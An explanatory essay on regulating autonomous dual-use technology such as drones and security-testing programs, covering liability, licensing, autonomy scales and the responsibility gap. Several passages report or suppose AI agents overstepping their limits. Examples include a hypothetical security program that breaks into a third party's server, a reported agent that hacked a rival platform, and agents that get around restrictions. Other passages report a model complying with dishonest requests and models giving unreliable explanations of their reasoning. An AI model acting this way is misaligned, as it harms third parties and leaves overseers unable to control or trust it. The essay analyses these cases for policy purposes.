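# Autonomy as a reason to regulate dual-use technology differently

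## What dual-use technology is and what autonomy adds

Dual-use technology has both legitimate uses and seriously harmful ones. Thiodiglycol, a common solvent found in some cosmetics, is also used to make mustard gas. A small drone can carry blood samples between hospitals or a grenade to a trench. A security-testing program searches a company's network for weaknesses so that the company can fix them, but a criminal can run the same program without the company's permission.

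Most rules for dual-use technology assume a tool that does nothing until a person operates it and stops when the person stops. A drum of thiodiglycol, for example, sits in a warehouse until somebody moves it. If its contents end up in a weapon, a person put them there, and if the drum leaks, a person probably stored it badly. Newer drones and security-testing programs fit this assumption less well, because someone can set them a task and leave them to work out the steps. Whether that difference justifies different rules on who pays for harm, what needs permission and who may have the technology is now debated in transport law, weapons policy and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI).

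### Two meanings of "dual use"

MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces the term "dual-use" to the years after the Second World War, when it meant a specific set of nuclear materials that could be used for energy or for weapons. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, quote European and US rules that still define dual-use items by their civil and military uses. The contrast between beneficial and harmful use came from biology. In 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences described a dilemma in which the same techniques can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. According to The Conversation's *Defining dual use research*, this contrast is now the most common way to think about the subject.

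The distinction between military and civilian uses does not match the one between harmful and beneficial uses. The packet switching that underlies the internet came out of military communications, and few people would call it harmful for that reason, while a burglar's use of a drone is both civilian and harmful. Software is dual-use in both senses (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2026). The Conversation adds a less familiar distinction between defence and offence. Its example is Project Clear Vision, in which American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents, by the US account to defend against them. That distinction suits the security-testing program rather well, since a probe used to defend one's own network is an attack when used on somebody else's.

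Definitions also differ on whether they cover accidents. The National Academy's wording covers only deliberate misuse. Harris and colleagues describe a broader proposal from analysts at the University of Maryland, which also covers research that does harm inadvertently. The choice between them may matter little for an inert tool, but it matters for a machine that picks its own steps. If a delivery drone flies into a crowd on a route nobody chose, the narrow wording doesn't count that as a dual-use problem.

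### Liability, licensing and access rules

Liability determines who pays after harm occurs. If a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, the driver or the driver's insurer pays the cyclist. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined* (2026), a US model jury instruction, defines reasonable care as the care that reasonably prudent people would use in similar circumstances. If the driver took that care and still hit the cyclist, the claim fails and the cyclist bears the loss.

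Strict liability, by contrast, makes the person responsible for a danger pay whether or not they were at fault, as the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability* explains. Courts reserve it for a few kinds of case; Quimbee's *Strict Liability* lists abnormally dangerous activities, animals and products. A firm that blasts rock may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution.

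Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. It could apply, for example, if a driver saw a cyclist in time but hit them because the brakes had been badly assembled at the factory. In most US states, makers and sellers are liable for such injuries however careful they were, according to LexisNexis in *Understanding the interplay between strict liability and products liability*. The injured person must still show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, for instance more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the European Union, a new directive applies product liability rules to software and AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). That exception could matter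 a good deal for machines whose software keeps changing after the sale.

Licensing requires official permission before someone sells a product, operates it, or uses it for a particular purpose. A person may need a licence, such as a driving licence, but so may a machine. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification for self-driving vehicles and their operators, including what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes as in effect a driving test for the vehicle.

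Access rules limit who may buy, receive, download or use a technology. A pharmacist who refuses to hand over a strong painkiller without a prescription is applying one. Export controls do the same between countries. For example, the roughly forty governments in the Australia Group agree to control exports of materials that a buyer could turn into chemical weapons. Access rules and licensing overlap, since an exporter often needs a licence to ship a controlled item. But a licensing authority mainly checks whether the technology or its operator is safe enough, while an export-control officer mainly checks who will end up with it.

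### Automation, autonomy and capability

Sellers use the word "autonomous" loosely. The trade site Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) warns buyers that on a drone's specification sheet, the word can mean anything from flying between preset points to making decisions about the mission under unexpected pressure.

An automated machine carries out steps that a person fixed beforehand, as a washing machine does. Trading programs on financial exchanges buy and sell at great scale without anyone approving each trade. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) nevertheless treats them as lacking autonomy, because they rigidly execute strategies that firms programmed, which makes the firms the real decision-makers.

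Other definitions would sort the same programs differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) measure autonomy by how far the designers let a system operate without its user's involvement. (An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps and carries them out with software tools.) They count as highly autonomous an agent that has no tool except a calculator but runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. Taken literally, their test would give an unattended trading program a high score too. A statute that borrows its definition from one of these papers will therefore regulate a different set of machines from a statute that borrows from the other.

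The difficulty goes away if we define a system's degree of autonomy as how much it both decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own and one with little autonomy often pauses for approval. By this definition, the trading program does a great deal but decides little.

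A machine can also be more than an inert tool even if it decides very little. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a land mine, which is about as simple as a toaster but keeps working long after the soldier who laid it has left.

Capability, meaning how well a system performs, is also separate from autonomy. Feng and colleagues observe that a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can work alone on small, well-defined tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, compares this to office life, where an employee may be able to do a job but still need a manager's approval. ExxonMobil rates what a system can do separately from what it may do. The first rating sets an upper limit on the second but does not determine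 it.

Autonomy and capability are easy to confuse, partly because they tend to rise together, since few people leave a weak system alone with a hard task. Measurement adds to the confusion because most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on tests of its capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This is a problem for anyone who wants to write a numbered autonomy scale into law.

### The loop, the goal and the means

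Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role by their place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve an action, as when a customer must confirm a payment in a banking app. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver uses cruise control with a foot near the brake. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in, as with an airbag, which inflates faster than anyone could react.

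A machine can be autonomous without being sophisticated. The US military's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Autonomy also depends on the task, and Scharre and Horowitz call it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the function. A mine and a toaster both run with the human out of the loop, but the mine raises concern because of what it does. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, but a passenger still picks the destination.

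Reed and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's goal autonomy, the freedom to choose what to achieve, from its solution autonomy, the freedom to choose how. On their account, the agent has solution autonomy, but only its human user has goal autonomy. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) place hacking software along a line. At one end is a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker, who decides which to try. Further along is a system that can win a staged hacking contest by itself. At the far end is one that plans and carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction. If the security-testing program were of this last kind, the user might say only "find out whether an outsider could reach our customer records", and the software would choose which machines to probe, in what order and by what method, and change its plan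 when something failed.

Because the user never chose those steps, they can be surprising. An agent may enlist other, untrustworthy agents or get around a restriction that blocks its goal. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

Goals and means are not always easy to separate. The instruction "scan these ten servers" leaves the software very little to decide, but "keep our network safe" leaves it many choices, including some that most people would call goals.

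The word "user" also needs care. Reed and colleagues distinguish between the developer, who creates and trains an AI model, the deployer, who adapts it for a particular purpose, and the user, who puts it to work. A fourth party, the recipient, feels the effects but has no part in producing them. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer", so a drafter who copies a clause from the Act can easily put a duty on the wrong company.

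### One drone in four versions

A farmer owns a drone with a tank and a nozzle for spraying weeds. With a different liquid in the tank, it would be a weapon.

The farmer steers the simplest kind of crop-spraying drone with a remote control and presses a button to spray. Software keeps the aircraft level, but the farmer decides where it goes, what it sprays and when, so the drone is an inert tool, or very nearly one.

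Now the farmer draws a route on a map the evening before, and the drone follows it in the morning. The farmer has still decided everything, only earlier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls this automatic flight in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). The agency considers it essential that a remote pilot can take over, because nobody has programmed the drone for unforeseen events, such as a walker wandering into the field.

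Next, the farmer marks a patch of thistles and leaves the flight to the drone, which plans a path, avoids the trees and changes course when the wind picks up. The farmer chose only the target, so if the drone passes low over a neighbour's yard, no person picked that path. EASA calls a drone autonomous if it can handle surprises such as a change in the wind without a pilot. The agency excludes autonomous drones from its "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, because these drones need a level of technical verification that the category does not provide.

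Finally the farmer tells the drone to clear the weeds from the field. The drone sorts weeds from crop and sprays the plants it classes as weeds, so it now chooses each target. The US military draws one of its main distinctions here. In the definitions the Congressional Research Service sets out, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while a lethal autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by the operator. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself to a target the operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, like the drone that flies itself to the thistles.

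| Version of the drone | Who chose the goal | Who chose the target | Who chose the route | Who steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by hand | Farmer | Farmer | Farmer | Farmer |
| Follows a set route | Farmer | Farmer | Farmer, in advance | Drone |
| Finds its own way to a named target | Farmer | Farmer | Drone | Drone |
| Picks its own targets | Farmer | Drone | Drone | Drone |

The person's place in the loop can vary within any row. The drone that picks its own targets could show the farmer a photograph of each plant and wait for a tap on the screen, which would put the farmer back in the loop. The drone on a set route with no radio link flies with the farmer out of the loop. Capability can vary too. If a target-picking drone has a poor camera and mistakes young beet for weeds, it does the job worse than the drone that flies to the thistles, even though it has more autonomy.

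The word "drone" in the table also leaves out some of the people involved. A developer trained the software to distinguish weeds from crops, and a deployer may have adjusted it for beet fields. When such a machine does damage, much of the legal argument is about whether either of them thereby "decided" to spray a particular plant.

### The decisions that face a rule-maker

Anyone writing or judging a rule for autonomous dual-use machines must settle several questions, and the early answers affect the later ones.

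1. Does autonomy change the reasons for regulating a technology, or do the existing reasons already cover it?
2. How can a rule measure how autonomous a product is?
3. If the rule relies on a human supervisor, how can anyone check that the supervisor is really in control?
4. Who pays when a vehicle that drives itself injures someone?
5. Who pays when a software agent causes harm?
6. Which products, operators or uses need a licence beforehand?
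7. Who may obtain the technology?
8. When must a person control a weapon?

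## Whether autonomy changes the reasons for regulating

A shop that sells a crowbar is not ordinarily liable for a burglary a customer later commits with it, and neither is the factory that made it. Lawyers call the burglar's free choice after the sale an intervening act, a later decision by another person that can relieve an earlier actor of legal responsibility. But if the customer has just named the house he means to break into, the shopkeeper who sells him the crowbar may share the blame.

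Makers of most dual-use tools rely on the same protection. It may not cover a machine that can take a harmful step no person chose, and that would be a reason to regulate such machines differently.

### How the law protects makers of inert tools

American gun law is unusually explicit that a user's crime can shield a weapon's maker from liability. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over a third party's criminal misuse of a gun. It allows suits over defects in design or manufacture, but if the gun fired because of a "volitional act" that was a crime, the law treats that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. A cashier shot by a robber therefore cannot use the defect exception to argue that a better safety catch would have prevented the shooting.

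Sellers who ignore an obvious danger get less protection. A dealer is still liable for negligent entrustment if he supplies a gun to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and that person then does so.

Mexico tried to use another exception, for makers who knowingly break the laws on gun sales. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The justices had little doubt that some dealers made such sales and that the manufacturers knew it. But a merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. He must do something to promote the crime, as a mail-order pharmacy did in a case from 1943. It sold one small-town doctor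 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, and offered him discounts to buy more. By Mexico's own account, the gun makers treated rogue dealers the same as honest ones.

Because the suit failed at that point, the justices never decided whether the gun makers' conduct was a proximate cause of the harm in Mexico. The gun makers won because they had not joined in the crime, which differs slightly from the reason for the safety-catch limit.

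The Court took a similar approach to copyright in March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Music companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving subscribers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. The Court reversed the verdict and held Cox not liable. *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement, which a copyright owner can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Both kinds of proof come from earlier cases about dual-use technology. In 1984 the Court protected the maker of a videocassette recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it held the distributor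 of the file-sharing program Grokster liable because the distributor had courted users of Napster, a similar program known for pirated music. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds of liability.

Neither decision gives the maker of a drone or a security-testing program general immunity, because one depended on a gun statute and the other on copyright law. In both cases, however, someone other than the defendant had plainly done wrong, either a dealer who sold guns illegally or a subscriber who downloaded songs without paying.

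### When nobody chose the harmful step

Suppose a company tells its security-testing program to find out whether an outsider could reach the customer records. The program discovers that the company's payroll provider has weak passwords, breaks into the provider's server and knocks it offline. Nobody at the company or the program's developer picked that target.

The first argument for special rules is based on cases like this one, where no person chose the break-in. A crowbar maker isn't liable for a burglary because the burglar chose to commit it, but here the developer has no such person to blame. A clause like the one in the gun statute wouldn't protect the developer either, since no human criminal caused the damage.

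That seems right, but losing an excuse does not make someone liable. Many inert products, like the badly assembled brakes in the earlier example, injure people without any wrongdoer between the maker and the victim, and product liability already covers them. An opponent of special rules can say that the payroll firm should sue on the same basis.

Product liability normally requires a defect, such as brakes that fail. But the program did what its developer built it to do, which was to find a way in that nobody had thought of. The developer will also say that the company made the real decision when it released the program on a live network. So the argument removes the developer's usual defence without settling who should pay, and a legislature may have to decide that.

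The argument also doesn't apply to deliberate misuse. A thief who tells the program to steal a hospital's records has chosen to steal them, even if the program selects every server involved.

Courts faced a crude version of the problem two centuries ago. A spring gun is a loaded gun that fires when someone disturbs a wire stretched across a path or tied to a door. In *Bird v. Holbrook*, an English case of 1828, the owner of a walled garden had set one to protect his tulips and posted no warning. A young man climbed the wall in daylight to catch a neighbour's stray peahen, and the gun shot him in the knee. The owner had to pay damages. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars. The state's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 against them, reasoning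 that owners may not use a device to do what they would have no right to do in person.

These cases support both sides. Ordinary law still applied to the owners even though they were miles away or asleep when the guns went off, which suggests that a machine acting in its owner's absence needs no new doctrine. But a spring gun can't tell a thief from a boy chasing a peahen, while a gardener standing guard with the same gun would have seen the difference and probably shouted. Parliament evidently thought the absence of a person mattered, because in 1827 it made a special rule for a device that acts with nobody present, outlawing most spring guns while leaving ordinary guns lawful.

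Both owners wanted their guns to shoot intruders, so it was easy to hold them responsible when the guns did. The precedent therefore fits the thief who sends a program after hospital records better than the company that only wanted its own network tested. Part of the old objection to spring guns was also that they could not distinguish between the people who set them off. A machine that could reliably recognise a boy chasing a peahen would avoid that objection, even though it would be more autonomous than any spring gun.

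### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The second argument for treating autonomy differently is that a person harmed by an autonomous system may have to bear the loss. Liability for negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so if a system takes steps that its makers and users could not have expected, a negligence claim may fail against all of them.

Reed and colleagues frame the point in terms of knowledge and control, both of which a person arguably needs before they can be held accountable. One solution they consider is to hold owners responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee or a machine they chose to use. They observe that this responsibility is limited, because it depends on what the owner could foresee and what precautions the owner took. They also think AI agents are harder to predict than employees, partly because a system's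 tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot.

The law usually requires a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can foresee that it may bite, even if he doesn't know whom or when. Somebody who gives a program access to a network and lets it choose its own methods can likewise foresee that it will sometimes access systems it shouldn't. On this view, unpredictability is no excuse, because it is a known property of the product and a careful person takes precautions against it.

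This answer works well for the broad question of whether harm was foreseeable, but less well when a court asks what the defendant should have done. To show negligence, the payroll firm has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and the developer's engineers may be unable to say which one would have prevented this break-in. The system's own explanation may be unreliable. Reed and colleagues note that a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with how it reached its decision. A claimant with a good case could therefore lose for lack of proof.

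Strict liability avoids part of this problem, since the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, recommend strict or no-fault schemes for particular industries or firms instead of trying to work out which parts of a result came from the person and which from the machine. They argue that separating the two can be impossible in practice when a system's behaviour is partly random, changes with the user and adapts to the setting.

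Their footnotes cite a much older rule, under which the owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable for harm if he knows, or has reason to know, that the animal is abnormally dangerous. Animals choose their own actions, but courts could apply the rule without deciding what animals think, and it did not make the owner of every sheepdog strictly liable. Liability depends on the owner's knowledge of an unusual danger, which is closer to a test of consequences than to a test of autonomy.

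### Misuse without the labour

A third argument concerns people who intend harm. A criminal using an inert tool can do only as much damage as they have time and energy for. Breaking into a hundred companies by hand takes many hours, or accomplices who may talk. This limit is part of why legislators can tolerate a tool that a few people misuse, and it weakens if the tool does the work itself.

There is some evidence that AI autonomy has begun to reduce the human work needed for hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that AI performed 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. If the remaining human work were the only bottleneck, the same people could run roughly five to ten times as many campaigns. This is a rough inference, since the hardest decisions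 may take the most time.

The figures help the developer in one respect, because people still made four to six decisions between the developer's work and the harm. A court that asks only whether a person chose the harm will find that one did. The argument from labour is therefore a reason to revisit how much misuse the law can tolerate, but it does little to change who is to blame.

Critics reply that machines removed the labour long ago. A program that sends a million fraudulent emails follows a fixed script and makes no decisions, so the volume comes from automation in general rather than autonomy. This objection is stronger for crude attacks that send everyone the same message than for attacks that must be adapted to each target. When a fixed script meets an obstacle, it stops or tries the same thing again, whereas a system that can change its plan may find another way in. Autonomy thus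 extends automation to crimes that used to need a person's attention for each victim.

The other objection is that defenders save labour too. A program that can attack a hundred companies can also test their defences. Whether that cancels the harm depends on who adopts the technology first and how quickly defenders can repair the weaknesses they find, and will differ from one industry to the next.

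### A worked example of expected harm

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how these effects compare. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose 100,000 people use a security-testing program and 0.1% of them, or 100 people, are malicious. When they must carry out every step by hand, each makes 10 attacks a year. One attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs its victim $50,000. Together they make 1,000 attacks a year, of which 10 succeed and cause $500,000 of harm.

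Now the program chooses and carries out the steps itself, and each malicious user makes 1,000 attacks a year. If nothing else changes, there are 1,000 successes and the harm is $50 million.

The 99,900 lawful users matter as well. If each also sets the program 1,000 tasks a year, together they set it 99.9 million. Suppose that once in every 10 million tasks the program does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as breaking into the payroll firm, and that each incident also costs $50,000. That would be about ten incidents a year, adding about $500,000 in harm.

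| | Operated step by step | Chooses its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks by each per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm from misuse | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Harm that nobody asked for | none | about $500,000 |
| Total, before counting human mistakes | $500,000 | about $50.5 million |

On these numbers, misuse accounts for about 99% of the harm from the autonomous version. A legislature that worried only about machines acting on their own initiative would be addressing the remaining 1%. Halving the number of malicious users through access rules would save $25 million, compared with $500,000 from making the program perfectly obedient.

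The table leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the same work by hand. A tired engineer may test the wrong server or delete a live database. Autonomy lowers total harm if it prevents more than about $50 million of such mistakes a year. At $50,000 a mistake, that is about 1,000 mistakes, or one in every 100,000 tasks. If engineers make a mistake once in 50,000 tasks, the autonomous program prevents about $100 million of harm, and total harm falls by about $50 million. If they make one only once in a million tasks, it prevents about $5 million, and total harm rises by about $45 million.

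This comparison favors the machine because it assumes that people would otherwise have done all 99.9 million tasks by hand. If they would have done only a tenth of them, the machine prevents only a tenth as many mistakes. Engineers would then have to make a mistake once in every 10,000 tasks for the machine to break even. The extra tasks may be worth doing for other reasons, but automating them doesn't prevent any human mistakes.

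The hundredfold rise in attacks, on the other hand, is probably too high. It would require the program to take over about 99% of the work, but Anthropic reported 80 to 90%. With a tenfold rise, misuse costs $5 million, and the break-even point falls to one human mistake in a million tasks. The success rate is also unlikely to stay at 1%, because companies that face more attacks fix the weaknesses that attackers use.

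If the developer could block 99% of the attacks in the autonomous version, harm from misuse would fall back to $500,000. The autonomous program would then lower total harm whenever it went wrong less often than a person doing the same job. People usually have this comparison in mind when they say a machine is safer than a human driver or pilot, but it is fair only if criminals have no special reason to want the machine.

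### Whether delegation makes people less honest

The worked example kept the share of malicious users fixed at 0.1%. A fourth argument for special rules is that autonomy could raise that share. Many people who would like to profit from dishonesty hold back because they would have to see themselves acting dishonestly. If they can set a goal and let a machine work out the details, they may find it easier to ignore the dishonesty.

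*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard cheating experiment. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting all sixes earned the maximum of 60 cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a machine report for them, each instructing it in a different way. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

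| How the participant reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | 95% |
| Machine with rules | State what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine with training data | Pick one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

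Participants cheated more the less they had to spell out. A person can turn a dial towards profit without putting the lie in writing, as they would by writing a rule to report every roll of one as a six.

The figures need careful reading because honesty was defined differently in each group. With the dial, only the setting for maximum accuracy counted as honest, so anyone who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the actual numbers reported, and the main findings held. The machine in the goal group was a very simple algorithm that nudged the reported numbers up or down. The dishonesty was therefore associated with the freedom to give a vague instruction and had nothing to do with how sophisticated the machine was.

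A more serious objection is that people have always hired others to do wrong for them, so the proper comparison is with a human assistant. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in plain language, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted a machine to declare about 83% of their income, only slightly less than the 85% they wanted a human to declare. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* even reports more cooperation when people delegate to artificial agents, in a game where group members must contribute money to avoid a shared loss.

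The argument still holds in a different form, because human assistants sometimes refuse dishonest requests. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 42% of human assistants complied with fully dishonest requests in a die-rolling task, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In a tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The humans who refused did so even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. An employer who wants something dishonest done must therefore find a willing employee, which has always been a modest safeguard.

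It is hard to say how long this difference will last. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and developers can train a model to refuse. The researchers also tried adding warnings to the instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best across all the models. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models. A rule that requires "ethical safeguards" without naming the conduct to block might therefore achieve very little.

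Köbis and colleagues suggest that designers avoid controls that let users claim not to know how a machine will carry out their instructions. A drafter could make this a duty for tax software, for example, by requiring the user to approve a plain statement of any income the software leaves out. That would restore some of the discomfort of writing the lie down, but it wouldn't stop determined fraudsters, who feel no such discomfort.

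### The responsibility gap

The fifth argument comes from moral philosophy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He wrote that people traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does, but that it is unfair to blame someone for what they could not predict or control. Neither can in principle predict what a learning machine will do, and the machine can't take the blame in their place. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

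The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He argued that the programmer can't fairly be blamed if the army was warned that the weapon might choose badly, and neither can the officer who sent it out, because the officer did not select the target. He also argued that punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

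Matthias wrote that the manufacturer could not be held "morally responsible or liable", but someone can be liable without being morally responsible. Strict liability already makes people pay without blaming them, so a lawyer may not see a problem. A legislature can close the gap in compensation with a single clause saying who must pay, provided that party has the money.

Blame and punishment are harder to assign by statute. Most people would think it unjust to imprison an engineer for a death that the engineer could not have foreseen. The argument is therefore strongest where compensation is beside the point, as with unlawful killing in war, and weakest where compensation is mainly what the victim needs, as with a damaged car.

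Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), denies that the gap exists even for blame. Tigard argues that holding people responsible includes demanding explanations and expecting people to make amends or change their ways, as well as finding who was in control, and that these practices are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine. This is persuasive about everyday life. If a delivery robot knocks over a pensioner, her family will want someone from the company to explain, and the company can do so whether or not anyone there deserved blame. The argument is less persuasive about criminal courts, which deliberately lack that flexibility.

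Peter Königs (2022) instead asks those who believe in the responsibility gap to say exactly when it arises. One can blame an army for choosing to deploy a weapon it knows is unpredictable, without claiming that it chose each target. Königs then asks why a gap would be so bad if there were one. Storms and honest mistakes also harm people, and nobody demands a culprit every time. One could reply that people take less care when they expect to escape blame, but a company that must pay for the damage still has a reason to be careful.

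These objections leave the argument with a narrower use than Matthias gave it. The gap may still be real in some cases, but the objections show that a legislature can prevent most of the practical trouble by deciding in advance who must answer for a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, since the less people can control a technology or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to blame them. On that view, the argument supports giving somebody enough control to be fairly blamed, which is one reason rules on weapons so often require a human operator.

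### Capability and consequences as the trigger

Many people who accept some of these arguments still think rules should not be based on autonomy. They argue that what matters to a victim is how much damage a technology can do and how likely that damage is. On this view, lawmakers should set a rule's strictness by a system's capability and the likely consequences of using it, regardless of whether a person or the system chooses the steps.

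Existing law gives a good deal of support to the view that autonomy is not in itself the reason to regulate a technology. Governments control the chemical thiodiglycol because buyers could use it to make mustard gas, and blasting attracts strict liability because it is dangerous even when skilled people do all of it by hand. Neither involves an autonomous system, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner chooses its own route and nobody proposes to license it.

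A rule based on autonomy would also miss some of the worst cases. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has hardly any autonomy by the definition in the previous section, because it takes no action and its user reads each answer and decides what to do next. A rule that exempted every system with a human in the loop would exempt this chatbot, even though it could contribute to a massacre.

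Expected harm from misuse is the number of malicious users multiplied by the number of attacks each makes, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm each successful attack does. Making ten times as many attacks therefore increases expected harm as much as making each attack ten times as likely to succeed. The first change comes mainly from autonomy and the second mainly from capability, but because the increase in harm is the same, it is hard to see why a regulator should treat them differently.

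A manufacturer can escape a rule that burdens autonomous products by adding a button that the user must press before each action, and users will soon press it without reading the screen. The rule may also discourage machines that would be safer than people, such as self-driving cars if they turn out to crash less often than human drivers. Mukherjee and Chang arrive at an outcome-based approach for a different reason. They think it is often futile to ask which choices were the machine's.

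This seems largely right about whether a technology needs strict rules at all. None of the five arguments shows that a harmless machine becomes a public danger by acting alone. Even the argument from labour, which is the strongest on the invented numbers, works only if the machine has something harmful to do a thousand times.

The view is less useful for deciding who should carry the burden. Two of the farmer's drones may have the same tank and chemical, and the same chance of poisoning a neighbour's bees. The farmer is the person best able to prevent an accident with a drone steered by hand, but if the drone picks its own targets, the developer who trained it to recognise weeds may be much better placed to do so. Because capability and consequences are identical in both cases, a rule based only on them gives no reason to move the duty from the farmer to the developer.

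Regulating only capability can also overlook a simple remedy. A company can keep a very capable system and still require a person's approval before the riskiest actions. In the payroll example, the program could have asked for approval before it accessed a server outside the company. That would have reduced its autonomy at one point without reducing its capability. A regulator who could act only on capability would have had to make the program worse at finding weaknesses, which is what the company bought it to do.

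A drafter can decide whether the security-testing program needs special rules based on how much damage it could do. The drafter can then consider how far the program chooses its own targets when deciding whether the main duty falls on the company that runs it or the developer that built it.

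## Measuring how autonomous a product is

If a developer's duties depend on how much its product decides alone, someone has to grade the product's autonomy. Engineers and researchers have written several scales that could be used for this, though most were designed for other purposes. Since early 2026, there has also been some evidence of how much freedom people give AI agents in practice.

### The main scales

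Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the best-known early scale in 1978, while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT. The version engineers usually quote has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

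The motor industry uses the six levels in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which describe how a person and a driving system share the work:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed.
- Level 2: the system does both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person must take over when it asks.
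- Level 4: the system still works only in certain conditions, but if something goes wrong it can bring the car to a safe stop without help.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever a reasonably skilled person could.

These levels are a poor measure of how sophisticated a system is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. SAE International therefore treats the numbers as names, not as a ranking. It also excludes the choice of destination from the levels, since it regards that as the user's decision.

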